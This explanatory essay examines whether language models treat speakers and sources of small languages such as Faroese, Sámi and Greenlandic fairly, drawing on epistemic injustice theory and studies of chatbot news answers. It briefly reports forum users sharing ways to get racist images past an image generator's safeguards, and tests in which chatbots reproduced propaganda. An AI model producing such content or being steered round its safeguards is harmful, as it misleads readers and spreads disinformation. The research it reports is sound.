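# Whose Knowledge Language Models Carry for Small-Language Communities

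## The question and the places where models judge

Language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and a growing share of web search. Most of the text they learn from is in English and a few other large languages, but people also question them in many smaller ones. These questions often call for judgement, such as whether a claim is true, whether a newspaper is reliable, what a local custom means, or who started a war that two neighbouring peoples remember differently. Philosophers, linguists, computer scientists and journalists have studied whether the answers fairly reflect what speakers of those languages know. Philosophers call a wrong done to people as knowers epistemic injustice, which includes being disbelieved out of prejudice and lacking shared words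 for what one's group has lived through.

### How a question becomes a verdict

About 55,000 people live in the Faroe Islands, and most of them speak Faroese. Suppose one of them reads in the local paper that a salmon farm has polluted a fjord, and asks a chatbot, in Faroese, whether the report is true. The reporter has visited the fjord and talked to the people who live beside it. The chatbot's answer depends on four things that neither the reporter nor the reader has any say in: the text the model learned from, the ratings and rules its makers used to shape it, the web pages the system fetches for this question, and how the model weighs all of that.

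During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, then adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable. After trillions of these steps, it has picked up grammar, style and many facts, and it retains facts repeated on thousands of pages far better than facts mentioned on three. The University of the Faroe Islands' *FineWeb-2-fao* reports 95 million words of Faroese web text, while EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates about 11.5 trillion for English. So most of what a model learns about Faroese fish farming in pretraining probably comes from what outsiders wrote in English or Danish.

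A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but answers questions poorly, and alignment training changes that. People or other models compare several answers to the same question and mark the best one. The developer turns these marks into a score and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also write rules, for instance about disputed claims, and train the model to follow them. Much depends on who marks the answers. A rater who reads no Faroese cannot check an answer against the Faroese press, and may well prefer one that sounds careful and cites names familiar from elsewhere.

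Some effects of this stage are visible from outside. In April 2025 four Nordic fact-checking organisations turned twelve Russian propaganda narratives into questions and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025) reports that most answers recognised the propaganda, even when the question assumed that Ukraine had started the war. The fact-checkers inferred that the companies had trained their chatbots, or adjusted their search, against the best-known narratives. Rarer and more recent narratives got past the chatbots more easily. This is roughly what one would expect if protection extends only to disputes the developers have heard of, which probably don't include a quarrel over a Faroese fjord.

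A model's training doesn't include a report published this morning, so the system turns the question into a web search and gives the model the text of some of the resulting pages along with the question. Over fourteen days in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's stories from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). In a comparison of the same systems, accuracy was 89–97% with web search and 51–61% without it. More than 70% of all errors occurred because the search returned the wrong page or nothing useful. Given the right page, the models almost always found the right answer in it.

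All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89–91% for the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details from the Hindi originals. Even so, this was a favourable case, because Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and search engines index the BBC thoroughly. Suzgun and colleagues expect less prominent outlets to fare worse, and a Faroese newspaper is far less prominent than the BBC.

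Some direct evidence comes from a smaller language. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked how four chatbots answered news questions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, but Georgia's public broadcaster found that most answers "defaulted to widely available English-language summaries". This is one newsroom's reading of just over a hundred answers, and the EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages, but the finding is consistent with the Hindi result.

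Even when a search returns good pages, the model still has to reach a judgement. In the Faroese case the search might return the newspaper's article, a statement in English from the salmon company and a short item from a Danish agency, and the answer will depend on how the model weighs the three. Two chatbots can weigh the same story differently. In January 2025 Russian sources claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot had died in a missile strike on an aviation school in the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, and the Danish defence minister denied it. When the Nordic fact-checkers asked about the claim in Danish, ChatGPT replied that the information was conflicting. Copilot answered yes, citing only the Danish site of the Pravda network, a group of Russian-run websites that republish state media in rough machine translation. Outright refusals are rare. The EBU counted 17 among 3,113 questions.

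The language of a question can affect a model's verdict even when the model does no search. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages, asked for a one-word verdict and measured how strongly each model favoured "true" over "false". They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a true claim above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All eight models judged best in English. The average lead was modest, at 0.046, but Llama-3B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing, and nothing in its answers would have warned an Arabic reader. The gap was widest in the smallest models, so it may be narrower in the much larger systems behind commercial chatbots.

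Outsiders often cannot tell which of these stages produced a bad answer. Magnus Sahlgren, who leads language research at the institute AI Sweden, told the Nordic fact-checkers that it is hard to determine whether information comes from the model itself or from the web search. The difference matters because each stage needs a different fix. More Faroese text in pretraining would do little if the search engine ranks the Faroese newspaper on its fifth page of results, and a better search engine would not help if the model then gave more weight to the company's statement than to the newspaper.

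### Small languages and low-resource languages

Two properties of a language matter here, and people often confuse them. A small language has relatively few speakers, from a few hundred to a few million. A low-resource language has little machine-readable text, however many people speak it. Icelandic is small, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, but it has a written literature that goes back to the Middle Ages, a daily press, a national broadcaster and large digital archives. Yorùbá, in Nigeria and Benin, has tens of millions of speakers but is low-resource, because its speakers share much of what they know and argue about through speech and radio, and little of it reaches the web as text. Some languages are both small and low-resource, such as Northern Sámi, with perhaps 20,000 speakers across Norway, Sweden and Finland.

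Most research on "low-resource" languages concerns languages with millions of speakers. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026), an article about the communities that AI serves badly, defines low-resource languages as those without enough data to train AI properly, and names Kurdish, Swahili and Tamil, each with tens of millions of speakers. Many tests leave out even languages like these. Ahmad and colleagues compared English with Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

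Applying results from such languages to small ones requires care. Swahili has a market that a company might one day want to win, and enough educated speakers to staff a team of raters. A community of 20,000 may have a single newspaper, so a search that misses it finds no newspaper at all. Icelandic is small but can also mislead, because few languages of its size have comparable archives.

### Where models already judge

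The best figures on chatbots and news come from the Digital News Report 2026 of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. According to the University of Oxford, the researchers behind it surveyed nearly 100,000 people online, spread over 48 markets. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share of people who use a chatbot for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe.

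A third of these users (33%) ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is, as the Faroese reader does. Multiplied together, the two figures suggest that about one adult in thirty now uses a chatbot this way, though this is a rough estimate and the Institute asked about specific uses in only 45 of the 48 markets. The practice ranks high among uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. People in those places have few other assessments of a local outlet to weigh against a chatbot's.

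In 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, so roughly half of the users mostly take the answer as it stands. Trust is higher among people who use chatbots for news (44%) than among those who don't (17%). The Institute reports its results by market, not by language, so they don't show how often people ask such questions in Yorùbá or Faroese.

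AI search reaches people who never decided to consult a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews are short machine-written answers above the ordinary results. By March 2026 Google offered them in every market in the survey except France, although it switches them off for some queries about breaking news. They may be less reliable than chatbots at handling false claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots debunked most of the stories and did better than search engines at not passing them on uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. This result is more reassuring about chatbots than the Danish one, but claims that a great power spreads abroad attract fact-checkers, and a search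 can usually find reliable information about them. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, says the problem lies where credible coverage is thin or scattered across languages. Microsoft researchers have named these gaps "data voids", and small-language communities face them permanently.

Social media companies also use models in content moderation, to decide which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. The author of a post has not asked for this judgment and may never learn that a model made it. If the model reads the language badly, it can mistake a sarcastic remark or a quotation for the thing being mocked, and for a small language the company may employ no moderator who could correct the error.

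Models also grade other models. Researchers use these model judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Suzgun and colleagues had three model judges mark the chatbots' free-text answers against reference answers. Model judges are also used for small languages such as Estonian. AI Directory describes an Estonian benchmark that puts neutral, slanted and openly malicious questions to models in English, Estonian and Russian, with web search off, while another AI system scores the answers by whether they push back. Anthropic's Claude models took many of the top places, and Opus 4.7 scored 94.9 out of 100. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on Estonian research of this kind, instead emphasised that propaganda-style prompts can still steer many systems.

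Estonian has about a million speakers, and a score like 94.9 is only as reliable as the judge model's Estonian. A judge that misses a nuance can mark a poor answer as good, and the error stays in the table until Estonian speakers regrade a sample by hand. The same weakness can also affect training, because developers use model judges in alignment training and use models to select pretraining text. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025) describes this kind of selection for 20 languages.

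### Sources, concepts and histories

The question of fair treatment applies to three kinds of thing. The first is the local source, which is a newspaper, archive, institution, scholar or elder that speaks from within the community. A system treats a source fairly when it trusts the source as much as the evidence of its reliability warrants. The Faroese paper may get too little trust, while the Danish Pravda site, which publishes in Danish from servers in Russia, got far too much. Journalists in the region have begun to check which outlets chatbots rely on. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) put four questions containing Kremlin messages to the free versions of five chatbots, in Latvian and in Russian. It found that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, drew on Kremlin propaganda sources most often and that Gemini was the most neutral. Four questions are too few for a ranking, and chatbots change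 from month to month. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) is broader and examines which sources ten AI systems surface when people ask about news, politics and public affairs in Hungary.

Models also make judgments when they explain concepts. A Sámi *siida* is a group of families who herd reindeer together and share the use of particular land. A chatbot that translates the word as "village" leaves out the shared use of land, which a legal claim may depend on, even though each fact in its answer may be true. Global Voices complains more broadly that the answers of widely used AI tools reflect the outlook of English speakers in rich countries and present it as everyone's.

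Contested histories are past events or attributions on which communities hold documented, competing accounts. *Whose story wins?* (Pelevina and Mervaala, 2026) studied how chatbots handle these rival narratives in the Nordic countries, including those about the colonial treatment of Indigenous peoples. A good enough inspection would settle whether the salmon farm polluted the fjord, but with a contested history the dispute itself may be the most important thing to report. A chatbot that gives one side's account without mentioning the dispute has misinformed its reader, even if every date is right.

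## Epistemic injustice and what fair treatment would require

Complaints about chatbots in small languages often combine several problems, such as wrong answers, distrust of local newspapers, and local words that lose much of their meaning in translation. Philosophers who study epistemic injustice separate these problems and ask which of them wrong somebody and which are bad luck. Most of their distinctions start from *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), a book by the British philosopher Miranda Fricker. She was writing about people talking to each other, and it is not obvious how much of her account still holds when they communicate through a computer program.

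### Disbelief and missing concepts

A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. One of Fricker's main illustrations comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Ripley was involved in her fiancé's disappearance, but the fiancé's father dismisses her evidence as female intuition.

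Suppose a Sámi reindeer herder reports that eagles and wolverines killed forty of her calves this spring. The official who handles compensation grew up hearing that herders exaggerate, so he writes down ten. If her count was sound, he has wronged her as someone who knows things, apart from the money. He also stays ignorant, and so does everyone who later relies on his figures. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, stresses this wider harm, arguing that prejudice stops evidence, doubts and criticism from circulating, as well as knowledge.

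Many misjudgements of a speaker are innocent. Hearers have to decide quickly whom to believe, and Fricker accepts that they use stereotypes to do it. She defines these neutrally, as "widely held associations between a given social group and one or more attributes", and some are reliable, like the assumption that a family doctor knows medicine. A disparaging stereotype becomes prejudice when people hold on to it against the evidence because of how they feel about the group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells her example of Solomon, a boy from a small rural community where everyone thinks women are bad at abstract reasoning and nothing he sees contradicts it. His belief is false, but he is not to blame for it unless he still holds it after studying beside able women at university. Prejudice does not have to be a belief, either. Fricker notes that it can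 unconsciously shape a snap judgement, despite what the hearer sincerely thinks.

Hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means "to do with interpretation") arises before anyone judges whether to believe the speaker. Fricker's central case is Carmita Wood, who quit her job at an American university after a professor repeatedly groped her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only write that she had left for personal reasons, and the unemployment office turned her down. Neither she nor the office had the concept of sexual harassment, which a group of women later worked out by comparing experiences.

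However, a missing concept alone is not an injustice. Someone may have an illness that affects their behaviour and that no doctor yet understands. They can't explain themselves and may suffer badly for it, but Fricker calls this bad luck. A Faroese family with an inherited disease that no doctor anywhere has described would be in the same position. The gap is an injustice only if it exists because the group had less than a fair share in shaping the common stock of concepts, an exclusion Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation.

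Small-language communities usually understand their own affairs well but cannot make outsiders understand them. Fricker's later essay is mostly about such cases. Her example is the generation whose parents came to Britain from the Caribbean after the war. White Britons discussed whether to "accept" or "reject" the newcomers, who already thought of themselves as citizens and did not recognise the choice. An invented Sámi counterpart is a family that went to a land office some decades ago to defend its *siida*'s spring pasture. The form had one box for owners and another for tenants. The family knew exactly what a *siida* was and could explain it to any other herder, but had nothing to write on the form. Norway's 2007 reindeer husbandry act has since recognised the *siida* in law, much as "sexual harassment" became a term that employers had to know.

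### Silencing and refused concepts

In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the American philosopher Kristie Dotson examines how audiences silence speakers before their testimony is complete. She traces this silencing to pernicious ignorance, a predictable gap in an audience's knowledge that harms someone in a particular situation. The audience need not be at fault for the gap.

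Testimonial quieting happens "when an audience fails to identify a speaker as a knower", in Dotson's words, quoted in an interview with her in the online magazine The Feminist Wire. For example, a Greenlandic hunter might speak at a meeting about whale quotas while the biologists listen politely but write nothing down, because it does not occur to them that a hunter is a source of data.

In testimonial smothering, speakers withhold their own testimony. Warman (2021), in *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, says this happens when a misunderstanding would probably have serious consequences, the audience has already shown that it handles such testimony badly, and its incompetence comes from pernicious ignorance. Suppose a Greenlandic mother in Copenhagen plans to let her parents raise her son for a year, which her family regards as ordinary. She doesn't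 mention this to a Danish social worker because she has seen other families' arrangements recorded as neglect. Her account is therefore missing from the file and from any text that a language model could learn from, and no test of the model's answers will reveal the omission.

Dotson and Gaile Pohlhaus, another American philosopher, both wrote in 2012 about cases in which a concept exists but powerful people decline to use it. Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance. Her main example is the trial of Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which Fricker had used as a case of testimonial injustice. Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice. Catala (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?*, explains that contributory injustice differs from Wood's case because a marginalised group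 has already produced the concepts and dominant groups refuse to take them up. An example would be a mining company whose consultants still count only fenced land as land in use, years after the *siida* entered Norwegian law and even though herders have sent them the definition.

Fricker has accepted much of this. She agrees that many communities have sophisticated concepts of their own, and she places their cases midway between Wood's, where even the victim is confused, and that of a man who can explain his problem to almost anyone except the police. She still holds that hermeneutical injustice has no individual perpetrator. In her view, someone who resists a concept out of self-interest is to blame for that resistance but not for the whole injustice.

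### The theory applied to generative AI

In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) apply these ideas to systems that produce text and images. They distinguish four kinds of injustice, and their examples support some better than others.

*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model picks up prejudice from its training text and repeats it to a large audience. Kay and colleagues add a condition that is absent from Fricker's cases, which is that people must give the machine too much credibility and so believe it over the group it discredits. Their evidence comes from NewsGuard, which in January 2023 tried to get 100 false stories out of ChatGPT and succeeded with 80. Two months later the newer GPT-4 produced all 100. One request was for propaganda in the voice of the Chinese Communist Party about the camps in which China detained Uyghurs, and the answer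 described "vocational education and training centers". Kay and colleagues concede that this was a simulation. The testers asked for falsehoods, so the results show that the models could reproduce the stories, but not whether they would have done so in answer to an ordinary question. These models are also long out of date. In the case of the invented herder, the equivalent would be a chatbot that repeats a nineteenth-century traveller's remark about herders who cannot count, because the traveller's book is online and the herders' replies are not.

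*Manipulative testimonial injustice* requires someone who deliberately tries to discredit another person. Kay and colleagues give the example of users of the forum 4chan who shared instructions for getting racist images out of Microsoft's image generator. They also include false accusations that real footage is fake, such as a Missouri congressional candidate's claim that the video of George Floyd's murder was a deepfake. A salmon company could make the same claim about a villager's video of dead fish, and on an island without a fact-checker, people might well believe it.

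*Generative hermeneutical ignorance* is a model's failure to capture an experience that its makers never noticed was missing. In one set of images from the generator Midjourney, for example, Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors smile at the camera like Americans on holiday. A chatbot that translates *siida* as "village" fails in a similar way. Paula Helm and colleagues call a related fault in the design of language technology "language modeling bias". Kay and colleagues think that dialogue and education can repair hermeneutical ignorance between people, but that in generative AI it comes from the limits of the technology. That seems too strong for *siida*, since a few good pages in the training text or search results could correct the translation.

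*Hermeneutical access injustice*, the kind that bears most directly on language, occurs when a system gives people worse information because of who they are. Kay and colleagues argue that this happens to speakers of languages that developers have neglected. They rely on a 2023 experiment by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged members of the PKK, the Kurdish armed movement, the count was lower on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the largest Kurdish language. For Israeli airstrikes, the counts were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in one case the model was more likely to deny in Hebrew that the strike had happened. Kay and colleagues point out that an attacker who plays down deaths is usually trying to discredit the people who report them.

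This is good evidence that a model's answer about a physical event can depend on the language of the question. It does not show which count was right, and none of the four languages is small. Kurmanji has many millions of speakers, though far less text online than Turkish. Unexpectedly, the low count was given to someone asking in Turkish, the better-resourced language, and the harm fell on the Kurdish victims of the strike, whose deaths it played down.

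It is also doubtful that this is hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense. Her essay discusses British war films that left out Black soldiers, and she concludes that the audience had all the concepts it needed but lacked facts. A Turkish speaker likewise knows what a death toll is. Fricker's book treats the unfair distribution of information as a separate problem, like the unfair distribution of other goods. Unequal answers may be just as unfair in that sense, but the remedy is different. Correct figures would be enough in the airstrike case but would not help the family at the land office.

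### Prejudice without a mind

Testimonial injustice requires prejudice, and Fricker ties the worst prejudice to bad feeling about a group. A language model predicts tokens and has no feelings, so it seems unable to commit testimonial injustice. Fricker allows that prejudice can be unconscious, but even unconscious prejudice has to be in somebody's mind.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012) that justice is a property of the systems that gather and weigh testimony, as well as of individual hearers. Hearers judge speakers by markers of credibility, such as standard grammar, which people will lack if society has denied them a decent education. Hearers who rely on these markers may therefore repeatedly disbelieve the same people, even if none of the hearers is prejudiced. Anderson concludes that individual good character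 cannot fix this, and that institutions have to change how they collect and assess testimony.

Search engines and language models also depend on markers, such as links from other sites, mentions in Wikipedia and repetition across many pages. A Faroese newspaper has few of these, so it will score lower than a Danish agency on every one. Anderson's argument shows how this could be unjust without anyone involved being prejudiced, but it does not show that this case is unjust. Her grammar example depends on an already unfair education system, whereas the Faroese newspaper has few links mainly because few people read Faroese.

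The objection has no force against hermeneutical injustice, which on Fricker's account never needed a culprit.

### When ignorance becomes injustice

Fricker opens her 2016 essay by saying that ignorance is often a good thing, since finite minds must select what to learn. Developers must be selective too. If a model has little information about Faroese fjords because few people write in Faroese, that looks like the case of an undiagnosed illness, which disadvantages someone without wronging them.

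Languages with equally little text can have very different histories. From the nineteenth century until after the Second World War, Norway tried to assimilate its Sámi population, and for much of that time kept their languages out of the classroom. Many Sámi therefore never learned to write the language they spoke at home. That policy caused part of the shortage of Sámi text, so a developer who attributes the shortage only to the small number of speakers passes on the effect of an older injustice.

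Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an "Injustice"?*, proposes a stricter test with five conditions. The excluded person must suffer a disadvantage, face prejudice about their abilities as a knower, have a stake in the decision, know something relevant to it, and suffer other social injustices. Herders whose pasture is at issue could meet all five. The Faroese reader with a question about salmon has a stake, but belongs to a prosperous community that runs its own schools and press, and so would probably not meet the conditions on prejudice and other injustices. Catala would be less strict, because she defends Fricker's category of *incidental* injustice, which still requires some bias and is confined to one part of life, but can do serious damage.

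Dotson's pernicious ignorance requires only a predictable gap in knowledge that does harm, not bias, and it seems to fit language models best. A developer can measure in advance that a model is weak in Northern Sámi. If the model then gives a confident wrong answer about grazing rights, bad luck is a poor excuse, because the developer could have trained it to admit uncertainty far more easily than teach it the subject. The excuse is weaker still once speakers have reported the errors. The developer then resembles Solomon at university, and if it still does not respond, Pohlhaus's willful ignorance describes it more accurately.

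### Whether accuracy is enough

Someone could accept all this and still think the remedy is simple. Whether forty calves died is a matter of fact, and the number of people killed in an airstrike is the same in Turkish and Kurmanji. On this view, a system that reports such facts correctly in both languages has treated everyone fairly, and discussing credibility and concepts adds nothing.

Fricker would grant the starting point. In *An Interview with Miranda Fricker* (2018), she recalls that her doctoral work defended "perspectival realism", the view that the idea of many perspectives presupposes one world that they are all perspectives on. The injustice is that one group's perspective overshadows another's. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for AI design, departs further from the objection. Lockwood argues that all knowledge comes from some position, so no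 system can be neutral, and developers should add perspectives and open them to challenge instead of trying to remove bias. This is reasonable advice about concepts, but it helps little with the airstrike. The victims' relatives want to say that the lower count is wrong, and for that they need a fact that holds in every language. One of Lockwood's examples, diagnostic tools that misdiagnosed women with liver disease twice as often as men, is a plain failure of accuracy.

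Still, accuracy is an incomplete measure of fair treatment. A model usually has to decide whom to trust before anyone knows the truth. Suppose that national agencies are right in nine out of ten disputes with local newspapers. A model that always sided with the agency would be 90% accurate, but it would be wrong every time a local reporter had found something the agency had missed. The average hides the fact that these errors fall on the same people each time.

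An answer can also be accurate in every detail and still frame the matter in one side's terms. A summary of how far white Britons had "accepted" Caribbean immigrants by 1960 might contain no false sentence and yet leave out what the immigrants thought was at issue. Some African philosophers go further and question whether words such as "true" and "know" translate exactly between languages, but the argument here doesn't depend on their being right.

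### Local falsehoods and local minorities

A fairness standard that required believing local sources would protect local lies. The editor of a small newspaper may be the fish farmer's brother-in-law, and a government or company can take full control of a community's institutions. The standard would also let the people who already dominate a community's public discussion speak for everyone in it.

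Fricker's fair hearer notices that a prejudice may be at work and restores the speaker's credibility to the level the evidence supports, so for the most part the theory does not require deference. In cases of hermeneutical injustice, she advises the hearer to adjust credibility upwards, to make up for the speaker's struggle with inadequate concepts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, such a hearer also looks for further evidence, and reserves judgement when there is no time to find any. The upward adjustment makes sense for someone like Wood, who was struggling to find words, but it is no reason to believe a fluent editor about the oxygen level in a fjord.

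Fricker describes hermeneutical injustice as a lack of concepts. In *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority*, Romdenh-Romluc argues that it usually involves a clash between views of the world. If the remedy is for everyone to take up the disadvantaged group's understanding, it seems to settle the clash in that group's favour before anyone has examined it. Fricker's account has no general solution to this problem, which is a good reason to ask a chatbot to state a community's view properly without requiring it to adopt that view.

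José Medina argues in *Hermeneutical injustice and polyphonic contextualism* that any judgement about who goes unheard must consider the several interpretive communities that coexist in one society. Wood and the professor who harassed her were both local. A worker from the Philippines in a Faroese fish plant may find that neither the Danish agency nor the Faroese newspaper describes her working conditions as she would. Kay and colleagues want members of affected groups to collect the stories that discredit their group and judge whether a model's outputs repeat those stories. This is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the members, and minorities within the community, such as the fish-plant worker, are easy to overlook.

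### Three standards and a case in which they conflict

These arguments support three standards against which to hold evidence about actual systems.

Equal accuracy requires that people get correct answers equally often whatever language they ask in, and as often about their own surroundings as about other places. These two requirements need separate measurements. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 90% of general questions correctly in English and 75% of the same questions in Faroese. The 15-point gap is the language effect, because the facts are the same. If the model, asked in English, correctly answers only 50% of questions about Faroese affairs, against 90% of comparable questions about a larger country, the 40-point gap is the knowledge effect, because the model lacks the facts in every language. A test that translates English quiz questions into Faroese can detect only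 the language effect. The standard also needs a minimum level of accuracy, since a developer could close either gap by making the better answers worse.

**Credibility in proportion to evidence of reliability.** Kay and colleagues warn that any algorithm that assigns credibility automatically risks testimonial injustice. But a chatbot that answers from several sources has to weigh them, so it matters how much weight each should get. Suppose checkers found 950 of 1,000 reports by a Danish agency correct, and 19 of 20 by a Faroese newspaper. Both scored 95%, but there is less evidence about the newspaper. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next report is correct as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of correct reports and *n* the number checked. It gives 0.949 for the agency, 0.909 for the newspaper, and 0.5 for a newspaper that nobody has checked.

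Laplace's rule starts from the assumption that all levels of reliability are equally likely. Someone who knows that edited newspapers in the Nordic countries are usually careful might instead start as if they had already seen nine correct reports out of ten. The agency's figure barely moves, to 0.950, while the checked newspaper rises to 0.933 and the unchecked one to 0.9. The starting assumption hardly affects the estimate for a famous source but almost entirely determines the estimate for an obscure one. This assumption is a stereotype in Fricker's neutral sense, and it could contain a prejudice. A credibility deficit is the difference between the trust the evidence warrants and the trust a system gives, so anyone who claims to have found one in a language model has to defend an estimate of what the evidence warrants.

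A fair answer about a contested history should state each account in terms that the people who hold it would recognise, and give the evidence they offer. It need not give the accounts equal space or present them as equally well supported. In a related point about alignment training, Kay and colleagues argue that the supposedly objective "view from nowhere" is the dominant group's view.

The standards can conflict. In an invented example, a reader asks in Northern Sámi whether herders used a certain valley before the farmers came. The oldest document, a tax roll from 1760, lists three farms and no herders. Herding families say their ancestors brought reindeer there every spring, long before the farms.

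A test of equal accuracy needs one correct answer, which the test writers would probably take from the tax roll. A model that replied "the farmers came first" in both Norwegian and Northern Sámi would get full marks. Giving sources credibility in proportion to their reliability leads to a different answer, because tax rolls are good evidence about taxable farms but poor evidence about seasonal grazing that nobody taxed. Family memory over more than two and a half centuries also deserves caution, so the right answer is probably that the matter is uncertain. To state both positions fairly, the model would also have to explain that the herders count returning each year as use, while the farmers count buildings and fields. Both the uncertain answer and the explanation would lose marks on the test.

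It would help to settle first what the document records, then how much it can show about grazing, and then what each side means by "use". A long answer has room for this, but a one-word verdict or a two-sentence summary at the top of a search page does not. This order can also work against the herders. If archaeologists dated every reindeer pen in the valley to the 1800s and found no sign of earlier grazing, the model would have to tell the families, in their own language, that the evidence is against them on the date. The standard of fair statement would then apply only to how the model described their beliefs.

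## What the training text contains and what is filtered or rewarded

### How much text each language has

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few pages because those speakers live mainly in poorer countries. For small languages, part of the shortage comes from having few speakers. English web text contains an estimated 11.5 trillion words, about 120,000 times the 95 million words of Faroese. That is roughly 7,700 words for each of some 1.5 billion English speakers and 1,700 for each of the 55,000 inhabitants of the Faroes. If the Faroese wrote as much online per person as English speakers do, a model could train on more than four times as much Faroese, but there would still be about 27,000 times as much English. These figures are rough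 because the two word counts come from different collections.

Population does not fully explain a language's online presence. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the sites that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a large one. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) measured such mismatches for all 7,613 languages in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. They scored each language's vitality by combining its number of first-language speakers with a rating of how well parents pass it on and institutions support it. They scored its "digitality", or online presence, by combining counts from 159 billion pages of Common Crawl (a free archive of the web that many developers train on), 64 million Wikipedia articles, the datasets and models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the catalogues of language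 archives.

About 33% of languages scored high on both measures, and Khanna and Li call these Strongholds. Fading Voices, which are weak on both, make up 36%. Invisible Giants, which have strong communities but almost nothing online, make up 27%. Digital Echoes, which are stronger online than in daily life, often because of religious use or a diaspora, make up 6%. (The published shares add up to 102%.) The Invisible Giants cluster in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous Americas, whereas even fairly small European languages tend to have more online content than their speaker numbers would predict.

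Khanna and Li's labels are misleading. They describe the Invisible Giants as about 2,000 languages with millions of speakers each, but only around 400 languages have at least one million. They also write that they split each score at the median, yet 60% of languages end up in the upper half for vitality, which is impossible with a median. Judging by their charts, they seem to have split the scores at zero on a standardised scale instead. A "giant" may therefore have twenty thousand speakers, about as many as Northern Sámi. A "Stronghold" language doesn't necessarily have plenty of text either. The two groups with high digitality contain nearly 3,000 languages, but Wikipedia has only about 340 editions, and an entry in a language archive can raise a score without adding any text for a model to learn from.

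Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial rule and to later decisions about where to invest in keyboards, spell-checkers and other tools. The map fits that explanation, but it would also fit one based on present-day income. They also describe a loop in which poor models discourage people from using their language online, which leaves even less text for the next model. The loop is plausible, but they have data for only one point in time. The broad mismatch between a language's number of speakers and its amount of text is real, as Javanese and Icelandic show, but the four percentages are too rough to rely on.

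### Text that a language's speakers did not write

Counts like these do not record who wrote the text. Khanna and Li, like most builders of training collections, sorted web pages with software that predicts a page's language from patterns in its letters and words. The software labels a page Greenlandic if it looks Greenlandic, whether a fluent speaker or a translation program wrote it.

About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic, most of them Inuit. The Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia opened around 2003, and nearly twenty years later it had some 1,500 articles by hundreds of contributors, virtually none of whom spoke the language. MIT Technology Review reported on the edition in September 2025, and Pam (2025) reproduced the opening of that report in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic,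 took over the edition, he began by deleting almost everything. He guessed that only one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed, and he noticed more and more people pasting in machine-translated text. *Greenland*, an article from the Italian research institute Eurac Research, describes pages that looked plausible to outsiders but contained grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd facts.

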